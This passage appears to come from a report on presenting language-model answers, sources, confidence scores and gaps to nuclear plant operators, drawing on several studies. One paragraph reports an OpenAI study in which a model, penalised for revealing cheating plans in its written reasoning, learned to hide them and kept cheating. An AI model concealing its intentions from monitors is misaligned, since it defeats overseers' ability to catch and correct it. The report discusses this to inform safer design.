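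That was an open model from 2024, and current ones read screens much better. But VIPER already had all those values as data, so no model needed to read them from a picture.

Even if the model doesn't write the numbers itself, it can still choose the wrong sensor. If it wrongly selects steam generator A, the screen will show a real reading with a valid signal and the correct time, which may look more convincing than a made-up one. The full sensor name therefore has to be large enough to read at a glance. The model's wording can also be wrong. "Comfortably above the trip point" is a judgement, and a margin of 18 points may not be comfortable if the level was 60% five minutes ago.

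The same split would work for a traffic manager. The traffic system would supply the forecast number of flights, the time of the forecast and the airport's capacity, and the model would write the sentence about them.

### Argonne's fault explainer

A system from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, leaves both the diagnosis and the numbers to software other than the language model. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a test of the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors. The software has three parts: PRO-AID, which diagnoses faults; a "symbolic engine", which organises information about the plant; and GPT-4, which communicates with the operator.

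PRO-AID finds faults by checking whether the sensors agree with physics. One of its checks concerns a heat exchanger in which a hot stream of sodium warms a cold one. When nothing is wrong, the heat that the hot stream loses should match the heat that the cold stream gains. PRO-AID calculates the difference, called a residual:

residual = heat lost by the hot stream − heat gained by the cold stream.

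Suppose the two flows are equal, the hot stream cools by 100 °C and the cold stream warms by 100 °C, so the residual is zero. If the sensor at the hot stream's outlet then reads 10 °C too high, the hot stream seems to cool by only 90 °C. The residual is no longer zero, so either a sensor or the equipment is at fault.

One residual isn't enough to identify the fault, so PRO-AID calculates several, each from a different combination of sensors and physical models. Each fault disturbs a different set of residuals, and the tool compares the observed pattern with stored ones. In the experiment, the facility's operators added a false 10 °C to the outlet sensor's reading. About a minute later, five residuals had moved further from zero than measurement noise could explain. PRO-AID correctly diagnosed a fault in the outlet sensor, the one fault that matched this pattern.

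The symbolic engine stores how sensors, residuals and faults connect, computes statistics on recent readings, and passes the relevant information to GPT-4, which only has to put it into words. At the time, GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text. The operator can ask for the diagnosis or an analysis of one sensor, or type any other question.

In a July 2024 press release on Business Wire, Argonne wrote that the symbolic engine constrains the model's possible output, which "acts to eliminate hallucinations". The published evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The paper describes an engine that mainly controls what goes into GPT-4, and it describes no step that compares the finished sentences with PRO-AID's result before the operator sees them. Good input makes invention less likely, but a model can still misstate that input.

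The test was also very small. The paper presents one injected fault and four sample outputs, and doesn't count false statements. Even four flawless outputs would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a system that gets about half of its answers wrong. To show that fewer than 1% of answers contain invented information, testers would need about 300 answers in a row without any.

The four outputs are slightly flawed too. When asked about a neighbouring sensor, GPT-4 wrote that its readings were "becoming less consistent over time" before correctly concluding that it was operating normally. But GPT-4 had also described the faulty sensor as having a rising average, a growing spread and falling spectral entropy (a measure of how evenly a signal's energy is spread over frequencies). The main difference was that the faulty sensor had changed suddenly. An operator who read only the reasons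 might have suspected both sensors.

Two of the five residuals have the same name although they rely on different sensors. GPT-4's list of ruled-out faults also skips from F4 to F7. F6 is the diagnosis, but F5 isn't mentioned. The paper doesn't comment on either of these smaller oddities. They may come from the underlying data rather than from GPT-4, but an operator couldn't tell.

Argonne's design is still a good one, because a wrong sentence from GPT-4 doesn't change PRO-AID's diagnosis. The interface could build on this by printing the fault, residuals and sensors directly from PRO-AID, with GPT-4's explanation underneath. A filter could also reject any sentence that names a fault or sensor missing from PRO-AID's output, which would stop invented names but not false statements about real ones. Argonne has since described PRO-AID as successfully tested at the same facility, in Business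 Wire's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing*, but this refers to the fault-finding, not GPT-4's explanations.

Other designs have the language model do more of the work. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for chemical plants, can let a model rank the possible faults itself. The model may choose only from a fixed catalogue, and must list the evidence for and against each candidate and the checks that would tell them apart. The catalogue stops the model from inventing faults, but the model can still pick the wrong one, and it cannot name a real fault that is missing from the catalogue. The paper warns that a diagnosis is an inference and that a wrong one can affect which actions the planning software considers.

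The stored description of the plant can be wrong too. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) presents a nuclear application in which a language model builds that description from the plant's documents. Over five runs, it extracted critical logic, such as which components a function needs, with more than 90% accuracy. That is useful for a first draft, but if up to a tenth of the logic is wrong, the description meant to prevent the model's errors will introduce others. An engineer therefore has to check it before anyone relies on it.

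### When the search finds the wrong page

Limits and instructions come from documents, and searching them is often the weak point. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval at Idaho National Laboratory on 20 documents, totaling 6,662 pages, about the Farley nuclear plant in Alabama. They wanted to help engineers draft applications to run a reactor at higher power. Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, wrote the answers.

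The system passed an easy first test, in which the researchers turned a sentence from the documents into a question and the software found and repeated that sentence. The researchers then demonstrated five kinds of failure. In the table, psig means pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, and the containment is the sealed building around the reactor.

| Question | Answer | What went wrong |
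|---|---|---|
| What is the containment's peak design pressure? | 55 psig | The search found a generic document. Farley's own figure is 54. |
| The same question, typed as keywords | 54 psig, citing table 6.2-6 | The figure is right, but it isn't in that table. It came from the text of page 6.2-6. |
| Does the spray system keep containment pressure below the design pressure? | Yes, with a description | The search found irrelevant text, and the model answered from its training. |
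| Does the spray system raise or lower peak pressure in certain accidents, including an MSLB? | It lowers it | The model expanded MSLB as "Minor Stationary Leak". It means main steam line break. |
| What does MSLB mean? | "I don't know" | The term was on page 6.2-31, and the search missed it. |

The wrong pressure is the most worrying case, because a source link would seem to confirm it. An engineer who opened the source would find a sentence giving the design pressure as 55 psig. But the document is a template for many plants, and the square brackets around 55 mean that each plant should insert its own number. Displaying "Generic template, not specific to Farley" beside the answer would help much more than a link alone. Better still, the software could search the plant's own documents first and use the template only when they contain nothing relevant.

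The study can't show how often these failures happen, because the researchers chose the cases to illustrate them. In three of the five cases, the search failed before the model wrote anything, so a model that writes better answers would not fix them, though a current one would surely know what MSLB means and might notice the brackets. For the missing abbreviation, Mapes and colleagues note that a plain text search would have worked, and suggest combining it with the search by meaning.

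Retrieval usually makes answers more accurate, but the wrong page can also lead a model to confidently describe unrelated equipment. Walker and colleagues asked a model what a CWS is in a nuclear plant. The correct answer was the circulating water system. Without any document, the model described a "Condensate Water System". When given a text about a different system with the same initials, it described a "Criticality Warning System" and listed its detectors and alarms. It answered correctly only when given the right text.

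The most instructive case in the VIPER report is one it treats as a success. The researchers asked, "A fish got into the trash racks, do I need to report this?" Trash racks are the bars that keep debris out of the water intake. The software found three work orders from 2010 and 2011, and the model's output was that the Atlantic sturgeon "is not endangered and therefore not reportable", with a caveat that its information ended in 2011 and rules might have changed.

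The report highlights the key words in the answer because the work orders directly support them. The first two match the answer almost exactly, so a worker who opened them would have found that they backed it. But the US government listed the Delaware River's Atlantic sturgeon as endangered in 2012, so the advice was 12 years out of date when the report appeared. The question also didn't mention a sturgeon. The title of the third work order refers to a four-hour report to the NRC about a dead endangered animal, which should have suggested that some cases need reporting.

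The model's warning about the date was good and may have been enough for a careful reader. A safer interface would put "Latest record: 2011" above the answer. It would also send any question about reporting duties to the current procedure instead of old work orders, which only record past decisions.

### Checking statements automatically

Software can compare each statement with its source before the operator sees it. VIPER does this by splitting an answer into single claims, such as "the pump has a fixed trash rack", and having a second model judge whether the reference text supports each one. The score for the whole answer is

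number of supported claims ÷ total number of claims.

Walker and colleagues compared the chosen checker with human judgements. It approved 96% of the claims that people considered supported, but people agreed with only 77% of its approvals. For a safety tool, wrongly approving a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one. A checker of this kind would probably also approve the sturgeon advice, since it tests only whether the source supports the claim, not whether the source is still valid.

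VIPER uses the scores to colour the sentences. Green means the reference supports the sentence, darker green means stronger support, and yellow means the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. A sentence that contradicts the reference gets no colour, so the most dangerous sentences look like ordinary text. A designer should give these sentences the strongest mark on the screen or withhold them.

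### Do people open the sources?

Source links help only if operators open them, and a citation may discourage them from doing so. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The second result is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to check, and those who already had doubts may have checked more often. The first result should worry anyone who relies on citations for safety, including users of NIVA, because a numbered link can reassure people who never open it.

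Checking sources seems to help people who do it. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, participants who opened a source accepted 58% of answers when the source matched the answer and 16% when it was unrelated. Participants opened sources in 70% of cases when the answer began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% otherwise. But the study tested only six people, on quiz questions, so this is very weak evidence.

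In a larger study aimed at making checking easier, *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals wrote climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person used two versions of the assistant for 20 minutes each. Both had numbered badges that opened the source. The second also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely its words matched the source, and clicking a quotation opened the exact passage.

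With the underlines, people held the pointer over citations an average of 21.4 times, up from 3.5. About 95% of those 21.4 were on the new underlines, and pointing at the numbered badges fell to about 1.2 times per person, so the rise probably overstates the increase in checking. People opened sources an average of 2.6 times, up from 1.8, but this difference could easily be chance. Trust also rose, from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, although the same model wrote the quotations in both versions.

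Some of the detailed results are more encouraging. People pointed at each doubtful quotation nearly four times as often as at each green one, so the colours directed their attention. They also made more short visits to sources, lasting under 30 seconds, perhaps because the link took them straight to the passage. When the researchers later reviewed the 84 quotations marked yellow or red, they found that 79 were wrong. They didn't review the 1,256 green ones, so nobody knows how many errors the colours missed. They also didn't measure whether people noticed the errors, which a control room would need to know.

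The colours show only whether the quoted words appear in the source. The 55 psig answer at Farley would get a green line if it quoted the template word for word. Red and green are also a poor choice in many US control rooms, where a red light already means an open valve or a running pump. When Walker and colleagues demonstrated VIPER to staff at a nuclear utility's innovation fair, two people asked for colours that match the plant's.

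There is little evidence from nuclear workers on this question. In Walker and colleagues' usability study, seven people with some experience of maintenance work or its software went through VIPER with a researcher operating it. Most said they used its table of influential sensor readings to verify the diagnosis. That is encouraging, but people probably check more when they know researchers are watching than they would on an ordinary shift, and nobody tested whether they would catch a wrong explanation.

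Designers therefore shouldn't rely on operators to click links to sources. When an answer gives a limit or a required action, the exact sentence from the source should appear beside it, with the document and revision, so that the operator sees it without clicking. Other statements can link to their sources. Quotations take up space, and one participant in Xu and colleagues' study complained that they were "a big wall of text", so they must be reserved for the few statements on which a decision depends.

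### Written reasoning is not a record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This often improves the answer, but the reasoning may not be a complete account of how the model reached it, which makes it a poor source to show the operator. The model generates this text in the same way as the rest of its output. A line such as "First I checked the level, then I compared it with the limit" can describe a check that never took place, and the reasoning can leave out something that strongly influenced the answer.

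Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this penalty, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become more careful.

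Reasoning can still help a reviewer find errors. Badave and colleagues found that a yes-or-no mark for whether an agent's work was clear and justified separated faulty runs from sound ones with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A muddled explanation is therefore a good reason to doubt an answer, but a clear one is weaker evidence that the answer is right, and an operator under time pressure may take it for proof.

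The interface can show a log instead. Ordinary software, not the model, records each request to the plant data system, the value returned, each document the search found and the time of each step. If the model writes that it compared three level channels and the log shows a request for only one, the software can flag the sentence. The log doesn't show why the model chose its words. It is also tedious to read, so it suits an engineer investigating a strange answer better than an operator on shift.

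## Showing how likely an answer is to be wrong

Operators can't check every answer, so it would help if the screen showed them which ones most need checking. Designers usually try to do this with a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely an answer, or part of one, is to be correct. Developers have three common ways to produce this score, and none directly measures whether the answer is true.

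### Three ways to get a score

**Word probabilities.** Software can turn the probabilities that a language model assigns to its tokens into scores at almost no extra cost. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, took the logarithm of each token's probability, averaged the logarithms over the tokens in a word, and calculated

uncertainty of the word = 1 − exp(average log probability).

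Suppose a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −0.30, and exp(−0.30) is 0.74, so the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.74, or 26%.

This number measures how predictable the word was, given the text before it. If "shut" and "closed" fit a sentence equally well, each may get a probability of about 50%, and the software will mark a correct word as doubtful. A wrong word can also be predictable. In the Farley tests, a model answering from the generic document would probably have given "55 psig" a high probability, although the plant's own figure is 54. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) caution in *I'm Not Sure, But* that this kind of probability may not be what users mean by uncertainty.

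**Asking the model.** Software can instruct the model to add a confidence score from 0 to 100% to its answer. The score refers to the answer as a whole, which is closer to what an operator wants, but the model generates it the same way as the rest of the text. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of this at Idaho National Laboratory with AiVA, an in-house assistant based on GPT-4o. After AiVA correctly explained what trash racks are for, the researchers asked how confident the answer was. AiVA replied "highly confident" and gave as the reason that trash racks are a standard component. A model could give an equally plausible reason for a wrong answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research suggesting that the scores become more faithful when the model writes out its reasoning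 first.

**Comparing repeated answers.** The software can send the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. The answers can differ because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. In a simple version, it sends the question ten times in separate conversations, groups the answers by meaning and reports the share in the largest group. If seven of the ten answers are to close a valve, the score is 70%. The score measures how stable the answer is, so a mistake that the model makes every time scores 100%. An answer based on the wrong page may also score 100% if the search keeps returning that page.

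Comparing wording is easier than comparing meaning but less reliable. Lybeck and colleagues used cosine similarity, for which software drops minor words such as "the" and counts how often each remaining word occurs in each answer. This gives two lists of counts, A and B, and

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|).

A · B is the sum of the products of matching counts, and |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in A. Answers that use the same words in the same proportions score 100%, and answers with no words in common score zero. "Valve 12 is open" and "Valve 12 is not open" score 87% if the software drops only "is".

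Lybeck and colleagues put three questions to AiVA, each in three different wordings.

| Question | Similarity of the answers | Content of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| What are trash racks for? | 85–88% | Consistent, with no errors noted |
| How stiff is Inconel 690, an alloy used in reactors? | 63–95% | 207, 208 and 211 gigapascals, all valid at room temperature. None mentions that the value falls to 125.5 at 2,000 °F. |
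| How does stress affect the time operators take to act? | 77–79% | All say that stress slows operators. None mentions that some acute stress speeds them up and causes more errors. |

The 95% score is for two answers that differed only in the stiffness value, the one thing an engineer would want to know. The scores in the 60s were due to an extra sentence of advice in the third answer. Lybeck and colleagues asked all three versions in one conversation to imitate ordinary use, so the earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. A tool that relies on agreement should start a new conversation each time.

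### When 90% means 90%

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the share of answers that are correct. Suppose testers collect 200 answers that an assistant marked as 90% certain, and find that 150, or 75%, are right. The assistant is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Testers do the same for answers marked 80%, 70% and so on, and can average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more answers. If another 100 answers were marked 60% and 60 of them were right, the average gap would be (200 × 15 + 100 × 0) ÷ 300 = 10 percentage points.

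A small number of answers may not be enough to show that a score is wrong. If 15 out of 20 answers are right, the share is again 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so the 90% score could still be accurate.

Even a well-calibrated score is of little use unless it also helps separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. Suppose an assistant gets 150 of 200 answers right and marks every answer 75%. It is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't tell which answers to check. A second assistant also gets 150 right, but it marks 100 answers 95% and gets 95 of them right, and marks the other 100 answers 55% and gets 55 right. It is just as well calibrated, and the operator can find 45 of its 50 errors by checking only the answers marked 55%.

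Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that models were often overconfident, and Villavicencio and colleagues made the same point in 2026. They cite research from 2025 or earlier, and neither paper gives the gap between confidence and accuracy for the models on sale at the end of 2026. Newer models are much more accurate, which can shrink this gap without making the confidence scores more useful. If a model is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a score of 99%, the gap is only four points, but the scores don't help anyone find the one answer in 20 that is wrong. A plant or air traffic agency would have to use its own questions to measure both calibration (how closely the scores match accuracy) and discrimination (how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones), and repeat the measurements whenever the model or the document library changes.

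### Scores for words, steps or whole answers

Even a good score can affect people in unexpected ways, depending on which part of the answer it is attached to. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 US adults, nearly all graduates and none in a medical job. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions using answers that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had written in advance. Four of the model's eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

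Everyone saw the same answers, but only three of the four groups, each of 48 people, saw scores:

- One group saw a single score for the whole answer, drawn as a red bar. The model had supplied the number on request.
- Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it. Each had its own score, also based on numbers from the model.
- The last saw every word on a red background, which was darker where the word's probability was lower.

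In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without scores, and a dash means the researchers found no significant difference.

| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | – | 31.8%* | – |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | – | 24.7%* | – |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
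| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, and all three groups with scores did slightly worse than the group without them. The scores did not significantly change how long people took or how confident they were in the AI's answers.

Marking each word made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, possibly because a few dark red words make the rest of the text look approved. Agreement rose from 82.7% without scores to 88.6% with them for right answers, and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong answers. Some participants said the colours guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise".

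A method from Idaho National Laboratory helps to describe this result. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes comparing users' trust in a language model with its trustworthiness by means of signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. The usual measure of sensitivity, applied here, is

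sensitivity = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Zero means that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On the group averages above, sensitivity was 0.90 without scores and 1.02 with every word marked. This difference is small and could be chance. The word colours seem to have made people readier to say yes without making them much better or worse at spotting errors.

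When people saw a score for each step, most of the drop in web searches seems to have involved right answers, which is what a designer would want. They searched for 33.9% of the wrong answers but only 15.7% of the right ones, while the group without scores showed no significant difference. But the searches didn't lead to more correct decisions, and Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. That would be dangerous in a control room, because the diagram and the answer come from the same model.

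The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the three displays also differed in how they looked and how the software calculated the scores. A bar, a diagram and a heat map might have had different effects even with identical numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method. They didn't adjust the scores as a whole for overconfidence, and better scores might have helped more.

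The participants also had little chance of catching errors. One reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right. An operator who doubts an answer about a tank level can check the other level instruments and is trained to interpret them. A warning might therefore help operators more than it helped these participants. But operators who think the colours mean someone has already checked the text could be misled in the same way.

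### Putting doubt into words

A designer can also express doubt in words instead of numbers, by starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". Kim and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 404 US crowdworkers, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI, and others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

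When the AI expressed no doubt, people agreed with 80.9% of its answers and got 63.9% of the questions right. A first-person expression of doubt lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. An impersonal one had smaller effects, which weren't statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

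The researchers added the phrases at random, so answers that opened with doubt were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The phrases still helped, and looked better than the coloured words, because almost anything that makes people agree less with such an inaccurate tool will help. In the first-person group, the phrase raised accuracy on the AI's wrong answers from 43.6% to 52.0%, and lowered it on right answers from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those rates held elsewhere, adding doubt at random would raise overall accuracy only if the tool was wrong more than about 26% of the time. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost three percentage points. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a control room shouldn't copy the phrase without a score for how likely each answer is to be wrong.

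Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tied the wording to the model's confidence. *What large language models know and what people think they know* defines the calibration gap as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

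In online experiments, 301 people in the United States judged a language model's answers to questions from a large test bank, ranging from high school to professional level (UC Irvine, 2025). They generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, but judged better when the wording reflected the model's confidence. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in an answer and is right about 60% of the time on such questions, but a fluent explanation leads people to put the figure at 85%. The 25-point gap comes from the wording, so a designer could reduce it without changing the model. If the model's own confidence is too high, however, wording that conveys it accurately will pass the error on to the operator.

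### Displays that people like

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of colouring an answer according to how well it matched a source text. The designs coloured every phrase or word, coloured only the doubtful ones, or added numerical scores. The researchers showed them to 208 IBM employees in two experiments. In the first, 104 people read an answer about Beyoncé's films, together with a source they were told to treat as accurate. The researchers had written the answer themselves and made about half of it wrong.

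People preferred the version with every phrase coloured from red to green. All six designs raised their trust in the AI system, from 2.6 on a seven-point scale to between 3.2 and 3.6, although the text hadn't changed and half of it was wrong. In the second experiment, with a medical question and a personnel question, five of the six designs raised trust. Colouring every phrase improved people's ratings for ease of checking in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second. Putting a number on every word lowered that rating from 4.8 to 3.6 in the second experiment.

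Higher trust could be reasonable here, because most participants had already noticed that the answer was poor and then saw the colours flag its errors correctly. The few who had first thought the answer accurate trusted the system less once they saw the colours. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that such colours may help calibrate trust, but the colours in the first experiment came from scores that the researchers had assigned by hand. Participants also never had to make a decision or find an error that the software had coloured green, which is the real problem for an operator.

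The four studies measured different things. Kim et al. and Villavicencio et al. recorded people's decisions and whether they opened links, and Villavicencio et al. also logged web searches. Steyvers et al. asked people to judge how likely answers were to be right, which tests their beliefs but not what they would do next. Do et al. collected only ratings and preferences.

People can check an AI's answers much less often than they say they do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had relied on the linked sources for 64 to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but they had opened a link for only 31 to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links. The experiment also suggests that choosing a display by customer satisfaction could mean rejecting the one that works best. Participants who saw the first-person phrase were the most accurate of the three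 AI groups, but they were less willing to use the system, scoring 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 without the phrase.

### Idaho's work on nuclear staff

None of these participants were doing nuclear work. The closest attempt to fill this gap is *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University in Virginia. It reviews 41 papers on trust in automation and AI and sorts them into four groups: 21 on the trustworthiness of the system, nine on its performance, six on perceived risk and five on the operator's skill.

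An earlier analysis of many studies, which the review relies on heavily, found that people trust AI more when it performs reliably, but also when it seems to have a personality or a good reputation. First-person wording could therefore raise trust by making a system seem to have a personality, though Kim and colleagues found no sign that "I'm not sure" made their system seem more human. The same analysis found that people who understand AI better and have more expertise in the task tend to trust it more, so designers can't assume that experienced staff will be more sceptical. People rely on automation more in some dangerous situations and less in others. Yamani and colleagues add that nobody had yet studied trust in language models in connection with the particular risks of nuclear plants.

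In their review, Yamani and colleagues also suggest that six qualities of a language model, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy, probably add up to its overall trustworthiness, but they leave open how much weight each quality should have. A simple sum is a doubtful model for a control room, because it would let strong privacy make up for false statements.

In June 2025, the team was using a simulated nuclear chat screen to test how colour-coding a language model's output affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. It was also extending the work to compare university students with laboratory employees. No results seem to be public as of early December 2026.

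Eye tracking could show whether people who accept a wrong answer saw the red mark on a doubtful sentence and dismissed it, or never looked at it. Clicks and ratings don't reveal which happened. Skitka's experiments with students suggest that failing to look is often the main problem. If so, a designer should move or enlarge the mark instead of explaining it better. The recordings could also show whether people skip green text, which would make any error there harder to catch. Laboratory employees are closer to plant staff than crowdworkers are, but they still differ from a licensed crew in the middle of a shift.

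### Putting a score on a control room screen

Control rooms already use colour as a signal. Idaho National Laboratory researchers recommended few, muted colours for overview screens and strong colour for abnormal conditions. Shading every phrase of an answer from red to green, the design that IBM's employees liked best, would weaken that signal by colouring text that is mostly fine. A short label beside the few doubtful statements would keep strong colour available for abnormal plant conditions.

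The label also has to name what the software measured. In a screenshot caption, Walker and colleagues call the colours in VIPER, the pump diagnosis tool, "confidence ratings", but the colours reflect only support from a reference text. The outdated sturgeon advice also had that support. A maintenance worker would learn much more from "Supported by a 2011 work order" than from "high confidence". Sensor readings straight from the plant's data system need no language-model score, because the instrument's own validity signal is better evidence.

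The most useful display may be a simple flag on the answers with the lowest scores. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the software flags the 100 with the lowest scores. If 15 of the errors are in that group, an operator who checks only flagged answers will find an error about once in seven checks, assuming that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. That is frequent enough to keep the operator checking, whereas checking answers at random would reveal an error only about once in 50 checks.

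The other five errors are among the 900 unflagged answers, and operators may check those even less than they would without flags, because the software seems to have cleared them. For a required action or a safety limit, the operator should therefore check the source whether or not the answer is flagged. On less serious questions, the operator can use the flags to decide which answers to spend time checking, provided that the plant regularly checks a sample of unflagged answers to see how many are wrong.

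## Showing what an answer leaves out

A confidence score covers only the statements in an answer, and an answer can leave out something important even when every statement in it is supported. Suppose a supervisor asks why a tank's level alarm went off, and the assistant correctly replies that the readings show more water flowing in than out. But if the level sensor is drifting upwards and the tank isn't filling, the answer has left out the real cause.

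The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) uses a tank like this to show how one bad sensor can mislead an operator. The tank has sensors for the level and the outflow, and the computer calculates the inflow from them. When the level sensor drifts upwards, the calculated inflow rises too, so the display is consistent but wrong. A separate inflow sensor would expose the fault, because the level would seem to rise while the two flows stayed equal. The NRC also describes an experiment in which four groups of 11 college students diagnosed faults in a simulated pasteurising plant. Only the group with a full set of sensors and a graphical display got at least half of the diagnoses right.

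An interface can label the inflow "calculated from level" so the operator knows the two readings aren't independent. The NRC recommends that displays distinguish measured values from calculated ones for similar reasons.

An interface needs to show missing information differently from uncertain information. An operator can check a doubtful statement against its source, but has to look somewhere the answer doesn't mention to fill a gap. An operator who doesn't know about the gap has no reason to look, and may make an error of omission.

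### Five kinds of gap

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated a system that answers questions about research papers. All ten raised some form of incompleteness without being asked about it, including gaps in timelines and whole papers left out. In a control room or traffic facility, five kinds of gap seem to matter most.

| Gap | Statement on the screen | Can software detect it without asking the model? |
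|---|---|---|
| Data not available | "Level channel 3: no valid signal since 14:05. Not used." | Yes, from the signal's validity mark |
| Source not searched | "Searched: Unit 1 procedures. Not searched: work orders (system offline)." | Yes, from the search log |
| Time period not covered | "You asked about the last 24 hours. Readings start at 06:00." | Yes, by comparing the two periods |
| Alternatives not considered | "Compared 2 of the 14 listed causes of this alarm." | Only if a list of causes exists |
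| Question outside the tool's scope | "This tool does not cover event reporting. Use the reporting procedure." | Partly, by matching the question to a list of topics |

Nuclear plants already have methods for finding missing or bad data. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) recommends marking data as valid, invalid or unvalidated, where "unvalidated" means that the system couldn't check the data. The guidelines are not requirements, so a reviewer can accept a design that departs from them. Software can check that a reading is within the instrument's range, compare it with neighbouring instruments, or test it against physics, as Argonne's PRO-AID does.

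Even trained crews sometimes miss bad data that the screen doesn't mark. In a study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which the NRC summarises, two nuclear plant crews handled simulated accidents with some indications missing or wrong. They noticed the problem in most scenarios, but missed it in others while concentrating on other parts of the accident or on the details of a procedure. They also said they trusted the displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. Two crews are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that it is better to leave a value blank than to show one that may be wrong.

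Missing alternatives are the hardest gap to detect. If the alarm procedure lists 14 possible causes, software can count how many the assistant compared. Without such a list, the designer can prompt the model for other possible causes, but a model that omitted a cause once may omit it again. Questions outside the assistant's scope are also hard to detect, because an operator can ask about a forbidden topic in words that no list contains.

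Language models are also poor at noticing what is missing from their input. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text that the researchers had removed from a document. The models did badly, and did worse when less text was missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped substantially. If channel 3 has failed, the software should therefore give the model a row that reads "channel 3: no valid signal" instead of dropping the row. The software should also show the gap on the operator's screen, whatever the model writes about it.

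### "No problem found" and "not checked"

An assistant that finds no fault reports on a pump may have searched every report, or only some of them. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give an exact condition for when finding nothing justifies the answer "no". The evidence has to be complete for some scope E, and that scope has to contain everything the question asks about, Q:

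Q ⊆ E.

If an operator asks whether a pump in Unit 2 has any fault reports, a complete list of Unit 2's reports can justify a "no". A complete list for another system can't, and neither can the 20 reports that best match the question, so in those cases the right answer is "unknown". This is a serious limit on ordinary retrieval, which usually passes only the closest matches to the model and so can show that a report exists but not that none does.

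Min and colleagues tested three small models on 5,000 invented cases. With no special instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37 to 76% of the cases where the evidence didn't cover the question. They made the opposite mistake, answering "unknown" when the evidence justified a "no", in 1 to 22%.

The researchers paired cases that differed only in whether the evidence was complete or partial. When the text stated which it was, and the models had the rule and reasoned step by step, they got both cases right in 95 to 100% of pairs. When only the type of source implied it, they did so in only 6 to 15%, mainly because they treated partial sources as complete. Larger models may well do better, but the search software already has this information, so it should state plainly in the text it gives the model whether it fetched all 340 reports or only 20.

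The operator needs to see the same distinction at a glance. "No closures found" and "No closure data" look alike to someone in a hurry, but only the first is reassuring. The messages below therefore begin with different words.

| Question | Checked, nothing found | Not checked |
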